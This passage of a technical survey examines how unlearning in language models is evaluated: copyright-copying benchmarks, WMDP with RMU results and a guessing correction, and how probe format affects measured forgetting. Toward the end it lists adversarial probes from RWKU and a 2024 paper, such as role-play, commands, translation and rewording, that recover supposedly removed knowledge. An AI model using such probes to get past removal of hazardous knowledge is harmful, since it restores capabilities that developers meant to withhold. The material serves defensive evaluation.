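A token therefore becomes less likely in the output if only the small model trained on the forget set gives it a high probability. The best value of $\alpha$ was about 1.5. Over a broad range of settings, Merchant and Levy could not statistically distinguish the privacy results from those of a retrained model, whereas the results of the 2024 methods were mostly about 100% too high or too low.

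On News, the method is only marginally better than the strongest alternatives at removing knowledge, and weaker than some at removing verbatim text. Merchant and Levy suggest that simple filters do well on the verbatim test because its passages come straight from the training text. They also replaced the small neural models with trigram models, which only count sequences of three tokens. These did surprisingly well on some of MUSE's settings but failed almost completely on TOFU. Merchant and Levy found that the MUSE questions on which the trigram models succeeded were worded much like the training text. MUSE's knowledge score therefore depends more on verbatim recall than its name suggests, which is unsurprising because every answer is an exact quotation.

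### Copying without the same words

ROUGE-L can detect lightly edited copies, but it misses most paraphrases. For example, if the original sentence is "The captain locked the door and threw the key into the sea" and a model writes "The captain locked the cabin door and threw the key into the sea", the two share 12 words in order and the ROUGE-L F1 score is 0.96. If the model instead writes "He bolted his cabin, then tossed its key overboard", the only shared word is "key" and the score is 0.10, although the content is almost the same.

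Copyright can protect more than a work's exact wording. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, quote a US court ruling from 1930, which held that if it did not, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". US courts ask whether a work is substantially similar to the protected expression in another. In a novel, protected expression can include the sequence of events and the interplay of the characters. Facts and ideas are generally free to use. The fair use doctrine also allows some copying without permission, even where the similarity is substantial.

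An overlap score cannot settle these legal questions. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing legal conclusions from their experiments, and they discuss only US law. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that benchmark results are signals that a developer should reduce a risk. Liability also depends on access to the work and on defences such as fair use, which no single metric captures. In the rest of this section, "copying" means similarity above a researcher's threshold.

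### CopyBench: plots and characters

Chen and colleagues test literal copying with 758 snippets from 16 popular copyrighted novels. They give a model 200 words and compare its continuation with the novel's next 50, counting it as a copy if ROUGE-L is above 0.8. They report the share of continuations that are copies rather than the average score because most continuations have little in common with the book while a few are almost exact.

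MUSE's average can hide a few passages that a model still recites, even though a publisher would care a great deal about them. Suppose a model recites 5 of 100 passages perfectly, scoring 100 on each, and scores 15 on each of the others. Its average is 19.3, slightly better than the retrained model's 20.8 on News.

For non-literal copying, CopyBench asks a model to write an original story and checks how much of it comes from an existing novel:

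1. GPT-4 extracts about 20 important events from a study-guide summary of each of 118 novels. The summary also supplies a list of character names.
2. The model receives the beginning of a story, based on one of the events, and continues it.
3. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, checks which of the listed events occur in the story. Exact matching finds the character names, leaving out any that were in the prompt.
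4. A story counts as event copying if it has more than five of the events, and as character copying if it has more than three of the characters.

Chen and colleagues compared these automatic checks with human judgements. The character check was very accurate. The event check found 87% of the events that people found, but only 68% of the events it reported were really there, so the event figures may be somewhat too high.

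The table gives the percentage of cases above each threshold. Fact recall is the F1 score on questions about the novels.

| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-70B with MemFree | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 30.2 |
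| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 41.9 |

These models are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to current ones. Comparing the columns is more useful, because it shows that a model with a low rate of literal copying can still copy plots and characters. MemFree, a filter that rejects any token that would complete a word sequence from the protected text, nearly eliminated literal copying but did not change the copying of plots and characters. GPT-4-Turbo had less literal copying than GPT-3.5-Turbo but copied both plots and characters more.

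Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had mixed effects. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-70B showed less of all three kinds of copying than the original, but its fact recall was also a quarter lower. One openly documented instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-13B showed more event copying than the original, 1.5% compared with 0.3%. Telling models in the system prompt not to copy existing works made no consistent difference.

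Chen and colleagues did not test any unlearning methods, so CopyBench's results don't show whether gradient ascent and NPO resemble MemFree more than instruction tuning. One might expect them to, because they act on the wording of the forget set.

### CoTaEval: blocking the text but keeping the facts

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoTaEval, a benchmark that includes unlearning among the methods it tests. It assumes that a copyright owner has given the developer a list of works that the model must not reproduce, which in the benchmark are CNN articles and book chapters. It covers two situations, one where the model memorized the text in training and one where a search tool fetched the text and added it to the prompt. Unlearning can help only in the first, since a model can copy text from its prompt without having memorized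 it.

CoTaEval gives the model the opening of a text and compares its continuation with the original in eight ways:

- Two metrics look for exact matches, using the longest common subsequence of characters and of words.
- Five look for near-duplicates. They include ROUGE-L, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and the total length of all shared sequences.
- One looks for similar meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the metric is the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is close to 1 for texts with similar content.

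Wei and colleagues combine the eight metrics into a win rate, the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a random example and metric. The win rate depends on which methods were tested, so it can't be compared with figures from another paper.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning on the news articles. The two question columns give F1 scores, and MT-Bench rates the model's general conversational ability out of 10.

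| Method | Win rate (%) | Questions on blocked articles | Questions on other articles | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 4.7 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 4.4 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 3.3 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 1.5 |
| KL minimization | 61.4 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 1.5 |
| "I don't know" training | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 2.4 |

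Three of the four unlearning methods have the highest win rates, but they also damaged the model's ability to converse the most. Scores on questions fell about equally for blocked and other articles, so the methods did not affect the blocked material specifically. MemFree has a low win rate because its outputs often contained a misspelling or an extra space that broke the exact match but left the copied text readable.

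CoTaEval and MUSE both ask questions about news articles that a model is supposed to forget. MUSE treats a right answer as a sign of remaining memorization, whereas CoTaEval treats it as a sign of preserved utility, because facts are not copyrightable and a takedown should leave them in place. A model unlearned using NPO with retain training no longer recites the articles but still answers questions about them, so it fails one of MUSE's criteria but roughly fits CoTaEval's goal.

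Both benchmarks are reasonable on this point because removal requests can have different aims. A publisher can object to a model that prints its articles, but has a much weaker claim over the news in them. Someone who wants a model to behave as though it had never trained on the articles needs the facts removed too. An evaluator has to decide which of these was requested before judging whether a KnowMem score is good or bad.

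### CopyShield and calibrated similarity

It is hard to choose a threshold for similarity in meaning, since even passages from unrelated novels have something in common. To set theirs in *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared passages from five public-domain novels, including *Dracula* and *Frankenstein*, with passages from five unrelated books. The cosine similarities had a mean of about 0.33 and a standard deviation of about 0.095. The threshold is 0.625, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If the similarities were normally distributed, only one in a thousand would exceed it.

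They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the five novels for 20 passes and tested it with three kinds of prompts. The model should not continue a passage from a novel or retell a scene, such as Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Count Dracula, but it should still answer a short factual question, such as who Harker is. This combines CopyBench's focus on retelling with CoTaEval's focus on facts, and a defence has to distinguish between retelling a scene and stating a fact.

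None of the three defences could do so reliably:

- Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores of a small model trained on the novels, much as Divergence Decoding does. It reduced a measure of verbatim copying from 0.263 to only about 0.2, but it hardly ever garbled the output.
- Preference training teaches the model to prefer refusals to copied text. It cut verbatim copying to 0.002, but 58% of the answers to factual questions became repetitive or degenerate. On Mistral-7B the figure was 10% to 14%.
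- A classifier reads the model's internal activations and triggers a refusal before the model writes anything. Only 1 of 200 answers to the retelling prompts was above the similarity threshold, mostly because the classifier blocked 84% of those prompts.

The classifier's low rate shows that a refusal can be mistaken for the removal of copied content. Only the preference training changes the model's weights, so the other methods leave the memorized text in the model.

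Alshehyari and colleagues call their threshold a screening rule, not a legal finding. Because the threshold comes from pairs of unrelated books, a score above it shows only that an answer is about the same subject as the passage, not necessarily that it copies the passage. A reader's own summary of the scene in Dracula's castle would probably score high too, since it would mention the same people and events.

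### What MUSE would miss

The table sets the kinds of copying against MUSE's measures and lists another benchmark where one exists.

| Kind of copying | Does MUSE detect it? | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word continuation | Yes, but an average can hide rare cases | CopyBench's literal test |
| Continuation with small edits | Mostly, through ROUGE-L | CoTaEval's near-duplicate metrics |
| Retelling in other words | No | CoTaEval's and CopyShield's similarity metrics |
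| A new story with the same plot or characters | No | CopyBench's story test |
| Copying from a document in the prompt | No | CoTaEval's retrieval test |

KnowMem partly overlaps with the rows on retelling and plots, because a model that can't answer any questions about a novel is unlikely to retell it. But the answers are short phrases, so a model may get them right by recalling details, such as what Aunt Petunia said at breakfast, without being able to reproduce the plot.

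MUSE's retain set for Books is a fan wiki about Harry Potter, so the retrained model was trained on descriptions of the characters, the spells and presumably much of the plot. An unlearned model that matched it perfectly could still write a story that uses all of them. The retrained model is therefore the wrong standard for a rights holder who worries about imitation, and improving ROUGE or PrivLeak would not fix that.

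Plot and character tests matter mainly for fiction. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which uses CopyBench's character test in a small experiment on a new decoding method, notes that the events and people in a news article are facts and generally are not protected by copyright. An evaluator working with news can therefore focus on exact and near-exact copying, but one working with novels needs plot and character tests like CopyBench's in addition to MUSE.

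Literary style is harder to test with any benchmark that starts by fine-tuning. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate infringement under EU law, fine-tuned models on English and Dutch texts and found that nearly all of their answers became exact or almost exact copies of the source passages, so the models had learned more than style. MUSE's target model on Books also copies its training text, with a verbatim score of 99.8. A method that stops verbatim copying may have much less effect on a commercial model that was trained on a novel once or twice among trillions of tokens and can imitate its author without quoting a line.

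## Testing the removal of hazardous knowledge with WMDP

TOFU and MUSE test the removal of particular facts or texts. A request to remove hazardous knowledge specifies only a subject, such as making biological weapons, and a public test of the most dangerous facts would help attackers. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) therefore tests less sensitive knowledge close to the dangerous material. Its questions are all multiple choice with four options, and an unlearned model should do no better than guessing.

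### What the questions cover

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of hazard. In biology, the lowest is textbook knowledge, which a model should keep. The highest is something like a recipe for smallpox, which should not appear in a public benchmark. WMDP's questions come from the level in between, which includes expert virology and methods of reconstructing viruses. They hope that a model without this knowledge can't supply the most dangerous kind either.

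The questions relate to the dangerous knowledge in different ways:

- Some cover a precursor. Research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible, for example, is a step towards designing new ones.
- Some cover a neighbour. Chemistry topics such as synthesis range from harmless to highly sensitive, so the questions stay near the boundary.
- Some cover a component. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, and a question can deal with one of these.

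Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and the set cost over $200,000 to produce. They worked out the stages of an attack in each field, then asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. In cybersecurity, more than 60% of the questions are about finding vulnerabilities and building tools to exploit them. That stage is often the hardest, and once someone has packaged an exploit, much less skilled people can use it. The writers mostly avoided asking about defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because removing it would hurt legitimate users.

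At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. Li and colleagues deleted all questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

Papers report different sizes for WMDP because it has two versions. Li and colleagues first released 4,157 questions, but the version they published at the ICML conference later in 2024 has 3,668.

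| Subject | First release | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

Accuracy scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable. Cybersecurity questions make up more than half of both, so a score pooled over all questions would depend more on cybersecurity than on biology.

### The steps of a run

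A run has three steps and needs no fine-tuning beforehand:

1. Measure the target model's accuracy on WMDP.
2. Apply the unlearning method, using documents about the hazardous subjects and other documents about harmless ones.
3. Measure accuracy on WMDP again, and check for damage with MMLU and MT-Bench.

The method never trains on the WMDP questions, whereas TOFU supplies the exact questions and answers to forget. Removing hazardous knowledge means making the model forget a whole field, and any collection of documents covers only part of that field. Li and colleagues therefore want methods that generalize from the documents to the rest of the field.

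WMDP tests the removal of hazardous knowledge better in cybersecurity than in biology. The biology training documents include the papers used to write the questions, so a method may train on the same facts it is tested on, although in a different form. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub by keyword, had the language model Mixtral rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical content about offensive hacking, and kept only passages rated 9 or 10. These passages match the topics of the questions but need not contain the answers.

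Later papers do not always clearly separate the training data from the test questions. *GROM* (2026), which proposes a fast unlearning method, describes the biology questions themselves as the forget set. This may only mean that they are the test questions, since papers use "forget set" for both. If a method did train on them, a low score would be much weaker evidence of unlearning, because the model could have learned to fail those questions and kept the rest of its knowledge.

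The evaluator gives the model a question with four options and compares the logits for the letters A, B, C and D. The letter with the highest logit counts as the model's answer. The model therefore can't avoid a question by refusing, and a model that writes only nonsense will still get about a quarter of the questions right. Li and colleagues used a standard test program with a fixed prompt because small changes in wording can affect the results.

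WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, so *Forget What Comes Next* sets the goal at 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. A model that had never seen a hazardous document might score above 25%, since general knowledge of biology can rule out some wrong options. Reaching 25% may therefore require a model to forget more than it learned from the hazardous documents. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if it can still identify them.

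### RMU and the founding results

The WMDP paper introduced an unlearning method along with the benchmark. Its first version calls the method CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), while later versions call it RMU. CUT pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. Further experiments showed that the direction did not matter and that the method worked by making the activations larger, so RMU uses a random direction.

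Let $M(t)$ be the activations at token $t$ in one layer of the model during unlearning, and $M_0(t)$ the same activations in the target model. RMU minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|M(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|M(t) - M_0(t)\|^2\Big]$$

Here $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the documents to forget and to retain, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in document $x$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed during training. If $c$ is large, the first term makes the activations on hazardous text large, and the later layers have trouble processing them. The second term limits changes to how the model processes harmless text, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. RMU changes the weights in only three layers, which saves memory on large models.

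Although the benchmark comes with harmless documents about biology and computer science, RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The subject-specific documents were so similar to the hazardous ones that they tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

The table shows the results for RMU, not CUT, on the 3,668-question version of WMDP. All scores except MT-Bench are percentages. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD are older unlearning methods.

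| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 7.33 | 58.1 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 1.00 | 44.7 |
| with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 1.43 | 51.2 |
| with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 5.48 | 40.7 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 7.10 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 7.65 | 72.6 |
| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 7.59 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 8.30 | 68.2 |
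| with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 8.17 | 67.1 |

RMU removed far more hazardous knowledge than the older methods. It lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score by only one point, although scores in ordinary virology and computer security fell much more. The two versions of the paper differ most in their conversation results, with CUT lowering Yi-34B's MT-Bench score by 0.54 and RMU lowering it by only 0.06.

SCRUB's results show why a multiple-choice exam is not enough to detect damage. The model's MMLU score of 51.2 looks tolerable, but its MT-Bench score of 1.43 means it could barely hold a conversation. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes accuracy on WMDP and MMLU as the format most unlearning papers report. Reporting only those two numbers could easily leave a failure like SCRUB's undetected.

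Li and colleagues did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge in any of these runs, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities. Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8% after RMU, which suggests that the method did not simply make the model worse at every kind of hazardous question. Li and colleagues also think biology is a better target for removal than cybersecurity, since attackers and defenders need much of the same security knowledge.

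### Correcting for guesses

Raw accuracy makes a model appear to know more than it does. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Its accuracy is $p = k + (1-k)/4$, so

$$k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

| Zephyr-7B | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RMU | Known before | Known after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 52% | 8% |
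| Cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 25% | 4% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | 44% | 43% |

RMU roughly halved accuracy in biology, but by this estimate it removed about 84% of what the model knew about the subject. The correction also shows that Zephyr knew little about cybersecurity to begin with. A 16-point drop in cybersecurity accuracy therefore means that most of that knowledge is gone, while the same drop in biology would leave more than half.

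Some of the knowledge left after RMU is real and not just lucky guessing. The standard error measures how much an accuracy typically varies by chance. For a model that guesses on all 1,273 biology questions, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1273}} = 0.012$$

or 1.2 percentage points. An accuracy of 31.2% is about five standard errors above 25%, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. In cybersecurity, 28.2% is a little over three standard errors above. "Near random", a common description of such scores, does not mean that they are statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

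The correction is too simple because it allows only for full knowledge of an answer or a random guess. A model that can rule out two of the four options will be right half the time. If it could do this on a quarter of the biology questions and guessed at random on the rest, it would also score about 31%, without being able to narrow any question to one answer. The 8% estimate is therefore best treated as a rough measure of remaining knowledge rather than a count of facts.

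### Whether WMDP is a good proxy

A low WMDP score matters for safety only if it goes with a lower ability to cause harm. To link the two, we have to assume that a model that does badly on WMDP also lacks more dangerous knowledge, and that this knowledge would affect what an attacker can do.

To test the first assumption, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld from the benchmark as too sensitive. Zephyr's accuracy on these questions was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. RMU had therefore also removed knowledge that the experts considered especially hazardous.

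This evidence is useful but limited. With 122 questions, the margin of error is about ±8 percentage points, so the experiment could miss a moderate difference between the two sets. The withheld questions also came from the same writing process and have the same multiple-choice format. The experiment supports the claim that WMDP scores predict how well a model answers more sensitive questions of the same kind, but it did not test whether the model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

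Li and colleagues think that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. A model might also answer from memory without understanding the subject, since many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data.

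An objection to the second assumption is that attackers are held back by a lack of equipment and materials, not knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that automated laboratories and outsourcing may make these easier to get, and that some knowledge helps people get around such obstacles. Both points are reasonable, but neither measures how much a model's knowledge helps an attacker.

A laboratory trial offers more direct evidence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the reconstruction of viruses (reverse genetics), which is also one of WMDP's biology topics. A control group used the internet, while the other group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, chosen for their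 performance on biology benchmarks, ran without safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

Access to the models made no significant difference to completing the core tasks. Models that performed well on biology benchmarks therefore gave novices no clear advantage in the lab, which is a reason not to treat a high WMDP score as a direct measure of danger. This result doesn't undermine the claim about low scores, because the trial included no unlearned models.

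The trial is also limited as evidence about today's risk. A group of 153 people is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the comparison group could search the internet. Trained biologists might benefit more from the same answers than novices did. The models date from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. One practical compromise, which Li and colleagues suggest, is for biosecurity experts to test a model more closely when it scores high on WMDP.

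### Scores in 2026

Much of the current research still uses Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for example, takes it as the standard model for WMDP. Sharing a model makes methods easier to compare, but the scores are a poor guide to how those methods would work on a current model.

The next table gives percent accuracy before and after unlearning. UUE-L is a version of UUE that trains fewer parameters. NSRU, from *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), trains the model to give safe replies to hazardous prompts and limits the effect on everything else. PINT's result is for Llama-3-70B, a model ten times the size of Zephyr.

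| Method and source | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Li and colleagues | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| RMU, Wang and colleagues | 64.5 → 40.9 | 44.5 → 30.4 | 60.8 → 42.4 |
| UUE-L, Wang and colleagues | 64.5 → 35.8 | 44.5 → 33.1 | 60.8 → 49.3 |
| RMU, in the NSRU paper | 63.6 → 24.7 | 44.7 → 26.6 | 57.7 → 23.0 |
| NSRU | 63.6 → 27.3 | 44.7 → 27.7 | 57.7 → 56.5 (biology), 57.5 (cybersecurity) |
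| PINT, *Forget What Comes Next* | not tested at this size | 53.0 → 27.6 | 75.2 → 75.0 |

The best of these results are very good by WMDP's standard. NSRU scores 27.3% in biology, less than two standard errors above chance, and loses about one point on MMLU. Its improvement on the founding result is not quite like for like, because NSRU was run separately for biology and cybersecurity, whereas RMU removed knowledge of both from a single model. PINT's result shows that a much larger model can also lose nearly all of its measured cybersecurity knowledge and keep its general knowledge.

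RMU's three rows are the most useful for judging a published comparison. The models start from almost the same biology accuracy, but RMU removes a moderate amount of knowledge with almost no damage in the first paper, removes less and does heavy damage in the second, and ruins the model in the third. A new method can therefore look much better than RMU just because RMU did badly in that paper's experiments. UUE-L beats RMU in Wang and colleagues' test, but it removes less knowledge and does more damage than RMU did in 2024.

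One of Wang and colleagues' other comparisons needs checking. For RMU on Yi-34B, they report the same cybersecurity and MMLU scores as the 2024 figures, 29.0% and 70.6%, but a biology score of 51.2% instead of 30.7%. UUE scored 45.2% in biology on the same model, which is better than RMU if RMU's score is 51.2% but clearly worse if it is 30.7%.

WMDP scores close to 25% need as much suspicion as high ones, because they don't show whether a model has lost only hazardous knowledge or can no longer answer other questions either. In the third RMU row, MMLU has fallen to 22.95%, exactly the score that the same paper reports for gradient ascent after unlearning cybersecurity. The scores are probably identical because both models now choose the same letter for every question. Wang and colleagues found a similar collapse with gradient ascent, which reduced biology, cybersecurity and MMLU scores to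 between 24% and 25%.

A fair way to handle this trade-off is to tune every method to the same WMDP accuracy and compare the damage. *SAUL* (2026) did this on Zephyr, tuning each method to an average of about 25% on biology and cybersecurity. Its own method kept 54.2% on MMLU, and two others kept 54.0% and 53.5%. A fourth method, designed to resist relearning, kept only 41.4%. After correction for guessing, the scores are 22% for this method and 39% for SAUL, a much larger loss than the raw scores suggest.

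Papers also combine and present the scores differently. *SAUL* averages the biology and cybersecurity accuracies, while *UnlearningSoup* takes their root mean square, which gives more weight to the higher one. *GROM* reports one minus the biology accuracy, so random guessing scores 0.75 and RMU's original result would be 0.688. It treats higher values as better even above 0.75, which could reward a model for avoiding answers it still knows.

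Results on recent models are less encouraging than the best Zephyr scores. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) compared unlearning methods on Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Intern-S2. Most of the methods that did not ruin the model left WMDP accuracy far above chance, and the best and worst of these methods differed by at least 15 points in every setting. The paper's own method, REX, is for mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks. REX moves hazardous knowledge into sub-networks that the developer can delete. In biology, its accuracy was 11.6 points lower than RMU's on Qwen3.5 and 7.8 points lower on Intern-S2, but on Gemma 4 both RMU and gradient difference initially scored lower than REX.

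## Choosing how to question the model

TOFU asks direct questions, MUSE also gives the model a text to continue, and WMDP asks multiple-choice questions with four options. Each of these ways of questioning a model is called a probe. The same model can appear to lack knowledge on one probe and show it on another, so changing only the probe can make a failed unlearning run look successful.

### One fact, five probes

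Suppose a model was trained on an invented biography with the sentence "Ines Marlow grew up in Lisbon above her uncle's bakery", and a developer then tries to remove everything about Marlow from the model. An evaluator has five ways to test whether the model retains the name of the city.

| Probe | Example | What it can detect | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Where did Ines Marlow grow up? A. Madrid B. Lisbon C. Rome D. Athens | A memory too weak for the model to produce the name unaided | A guesser is right a quarter of the time |
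| Direct question | Where did Ines Marlow grow up? | Knowledge that an ordinary user would get | A refusal looks like forgetting |
| Blank to fill | Ines Marlow grew up in ____ above her uncle's bakery. | Memory tied to the original sentence | The rest of the sentence may give the answer away |
| Text to continue | Ines Marlow grew up in | Memorized wording | The model may know the fact in other words |
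| Two-step question | Which river flows through the city where Ines Marlow grew up? | Knowledge that the model can use but won't state directly | The model may know the city but not the river |

The results can differ widely even before any unlearning. *K-Bench* uses 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer. The next table compares models fine-tuned on these facts with the same models without that fine-tuning, using probes modelled on the three main benchmarks. All scores run from 0 to 1.

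| Probe | Llama-3.1-8B, with facts | Without | Qwen3.5-9B, with facts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (WMDP) | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Questions (TOFU's recall) | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Questions (MUSE's KnowMem) | 0.31 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| Continuation (MUSE's VerbMem) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Llama picked the right option every time, but its continuation score is barely different from a model that never saw the facts. The training data probably explains this. Qwen was trained on both the biographies and questions about them, while Llama was trained only on the questions. A continuation probe can only find text that the model learned as text, so a low score gives little evidence about whether the model learned a fact some other way.

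### Picking a letter and writing an answer

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats accuracy on WMDP as a sign of whether the model has truly forgotten, but accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the four options. Suppose an unlearned model gives the letters A to D logits of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and a meaningless token a logit of 14. The evaluator records "A", although the model would almost never write any of the four letters.

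*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve unlearning methods by testing Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP's biology questions, first as multiple choice and then with written answers. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another, scored the written answers. The entailment score, the share of answers that imply the right one, was 0.70 before unlearning.

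| Method | Multiple-choice accuracy | Entailment score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

NPO and RMU are nearly tied on multiple choice. NPO looks much better on written answers, but mostly because it damaged the model's ability to write. It pushed the logits of all four answer letters down to similar low values, and in a sample answer the model kept repeating one fragment of a word. RMU left the logits closer to their original pattern and changed the order of the options. Its sample answer was also meaningless, though it used ordinary words.

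RMU's results don't clearly show that a model can fail to pick the right letter and still write the right answer, because the prompts for written answers may have listed the options. After correction for guessing, RMU's multiple-choice accuracy of 0.27 corresponds to knowing about 3% of the answers, yet 16% of its written answers were judged right. The gap doesn't depend much on the judge, since a larger entailment model gave 17% and GPT-4o-mini gave 12%. But in the example that Fan and colleagues print, the original model's written answer starts with the letter of the right option, so that prompt evidently listed the options. If all the prompts did, a model that copied an option at random would be right about 25% of the time, and 16% would not be evidence of remaining knowledge. Removing the options from the prompt would make the test cleaner.

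The opposite failure, in which a model recognizes the answer but doesn't write it, is easier to establish. Refusing lowers only the score for written answers. Methods that train the model to refuse did worse than the others at lowering multiple-choice accuracy, but one of them, IDK+AP, had an entailment score of only 0.07.

Written answers can also show partial knowledge. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade written WMDP answers from 1 to 3 by how much they reveal. It also samples many answers to each question, because a single answer can miss knowledge that appears in others.

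### Blanks, questions and attacks in RWKU

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) has 13,131 probes about 200 famous people: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank probes, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial probes. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the probes, making the blanks by deleting facts from sentences on Wikipedia pages and the questions by rewording such facts. They kept only the probes that Llama-3-8B could answer before unlearning.

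The adversarial probes come in nine kinds:

- a command to answer, placed before the question
- an encouraging phrase after the question
- a role for the model to play, such as a historian
- several options to choose from
- a reversed question, whose answer is the person's name
- synonyms or aliases for the main terms
- background information about the person
- a solved example about the same person
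- a translation into French, German or Spanish

The table gives ROUGE-L recall on a scale from 0 to 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning targeted one person at a time, and the scores are averages over 100 people.

| Method | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial | All probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 12.8 |
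| "I don't know" training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 33.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 41.9 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 26.2 |

After "I don't know" training, the model kept 18% of its original score on questions but 85% on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The method trains only on questions, so the model learned to refuse questions about the person but could still supply most of the facts when filling in a blank. The pooled score of 33.1 doesn't show this difference, and it makes the method look better than gradient ascent, even though gradient ascent scores only about half as high on blanks.

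The pattern doesn't hold for every model. The same training lowered Phi-3 Mini's question score only from 47.4 to 46.6, so there was no refusal habit for the other probes to bypass.

Multiple choice was one of the four most effective attacks in RWKU, along with commands, encouraging phrases and reversed questions. WMDP uses the same format for its ordinary test. Some of the format's success as an attack may be due to guessing, since the right answer is already in the prompt.

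All the scores also depend on word overlap, which penalizes paraphrase and rewards shared wording, even in wrong answers. A method that teaches a model to give wrong answers in full sentences may seem to remove less than it does. Short reference answers reduce this problem, and an entailment model or a human reader can check the rest.

### Rewording and translation

Doshi and Stickland (2024) report in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that simple changes to a question can raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. They tested RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried 42 variants of the WMDP questions, including translations into 11 languages, versions without technical terms, questions rewritten as poems, and prompts that began with five solved questions from an unrelated subject.

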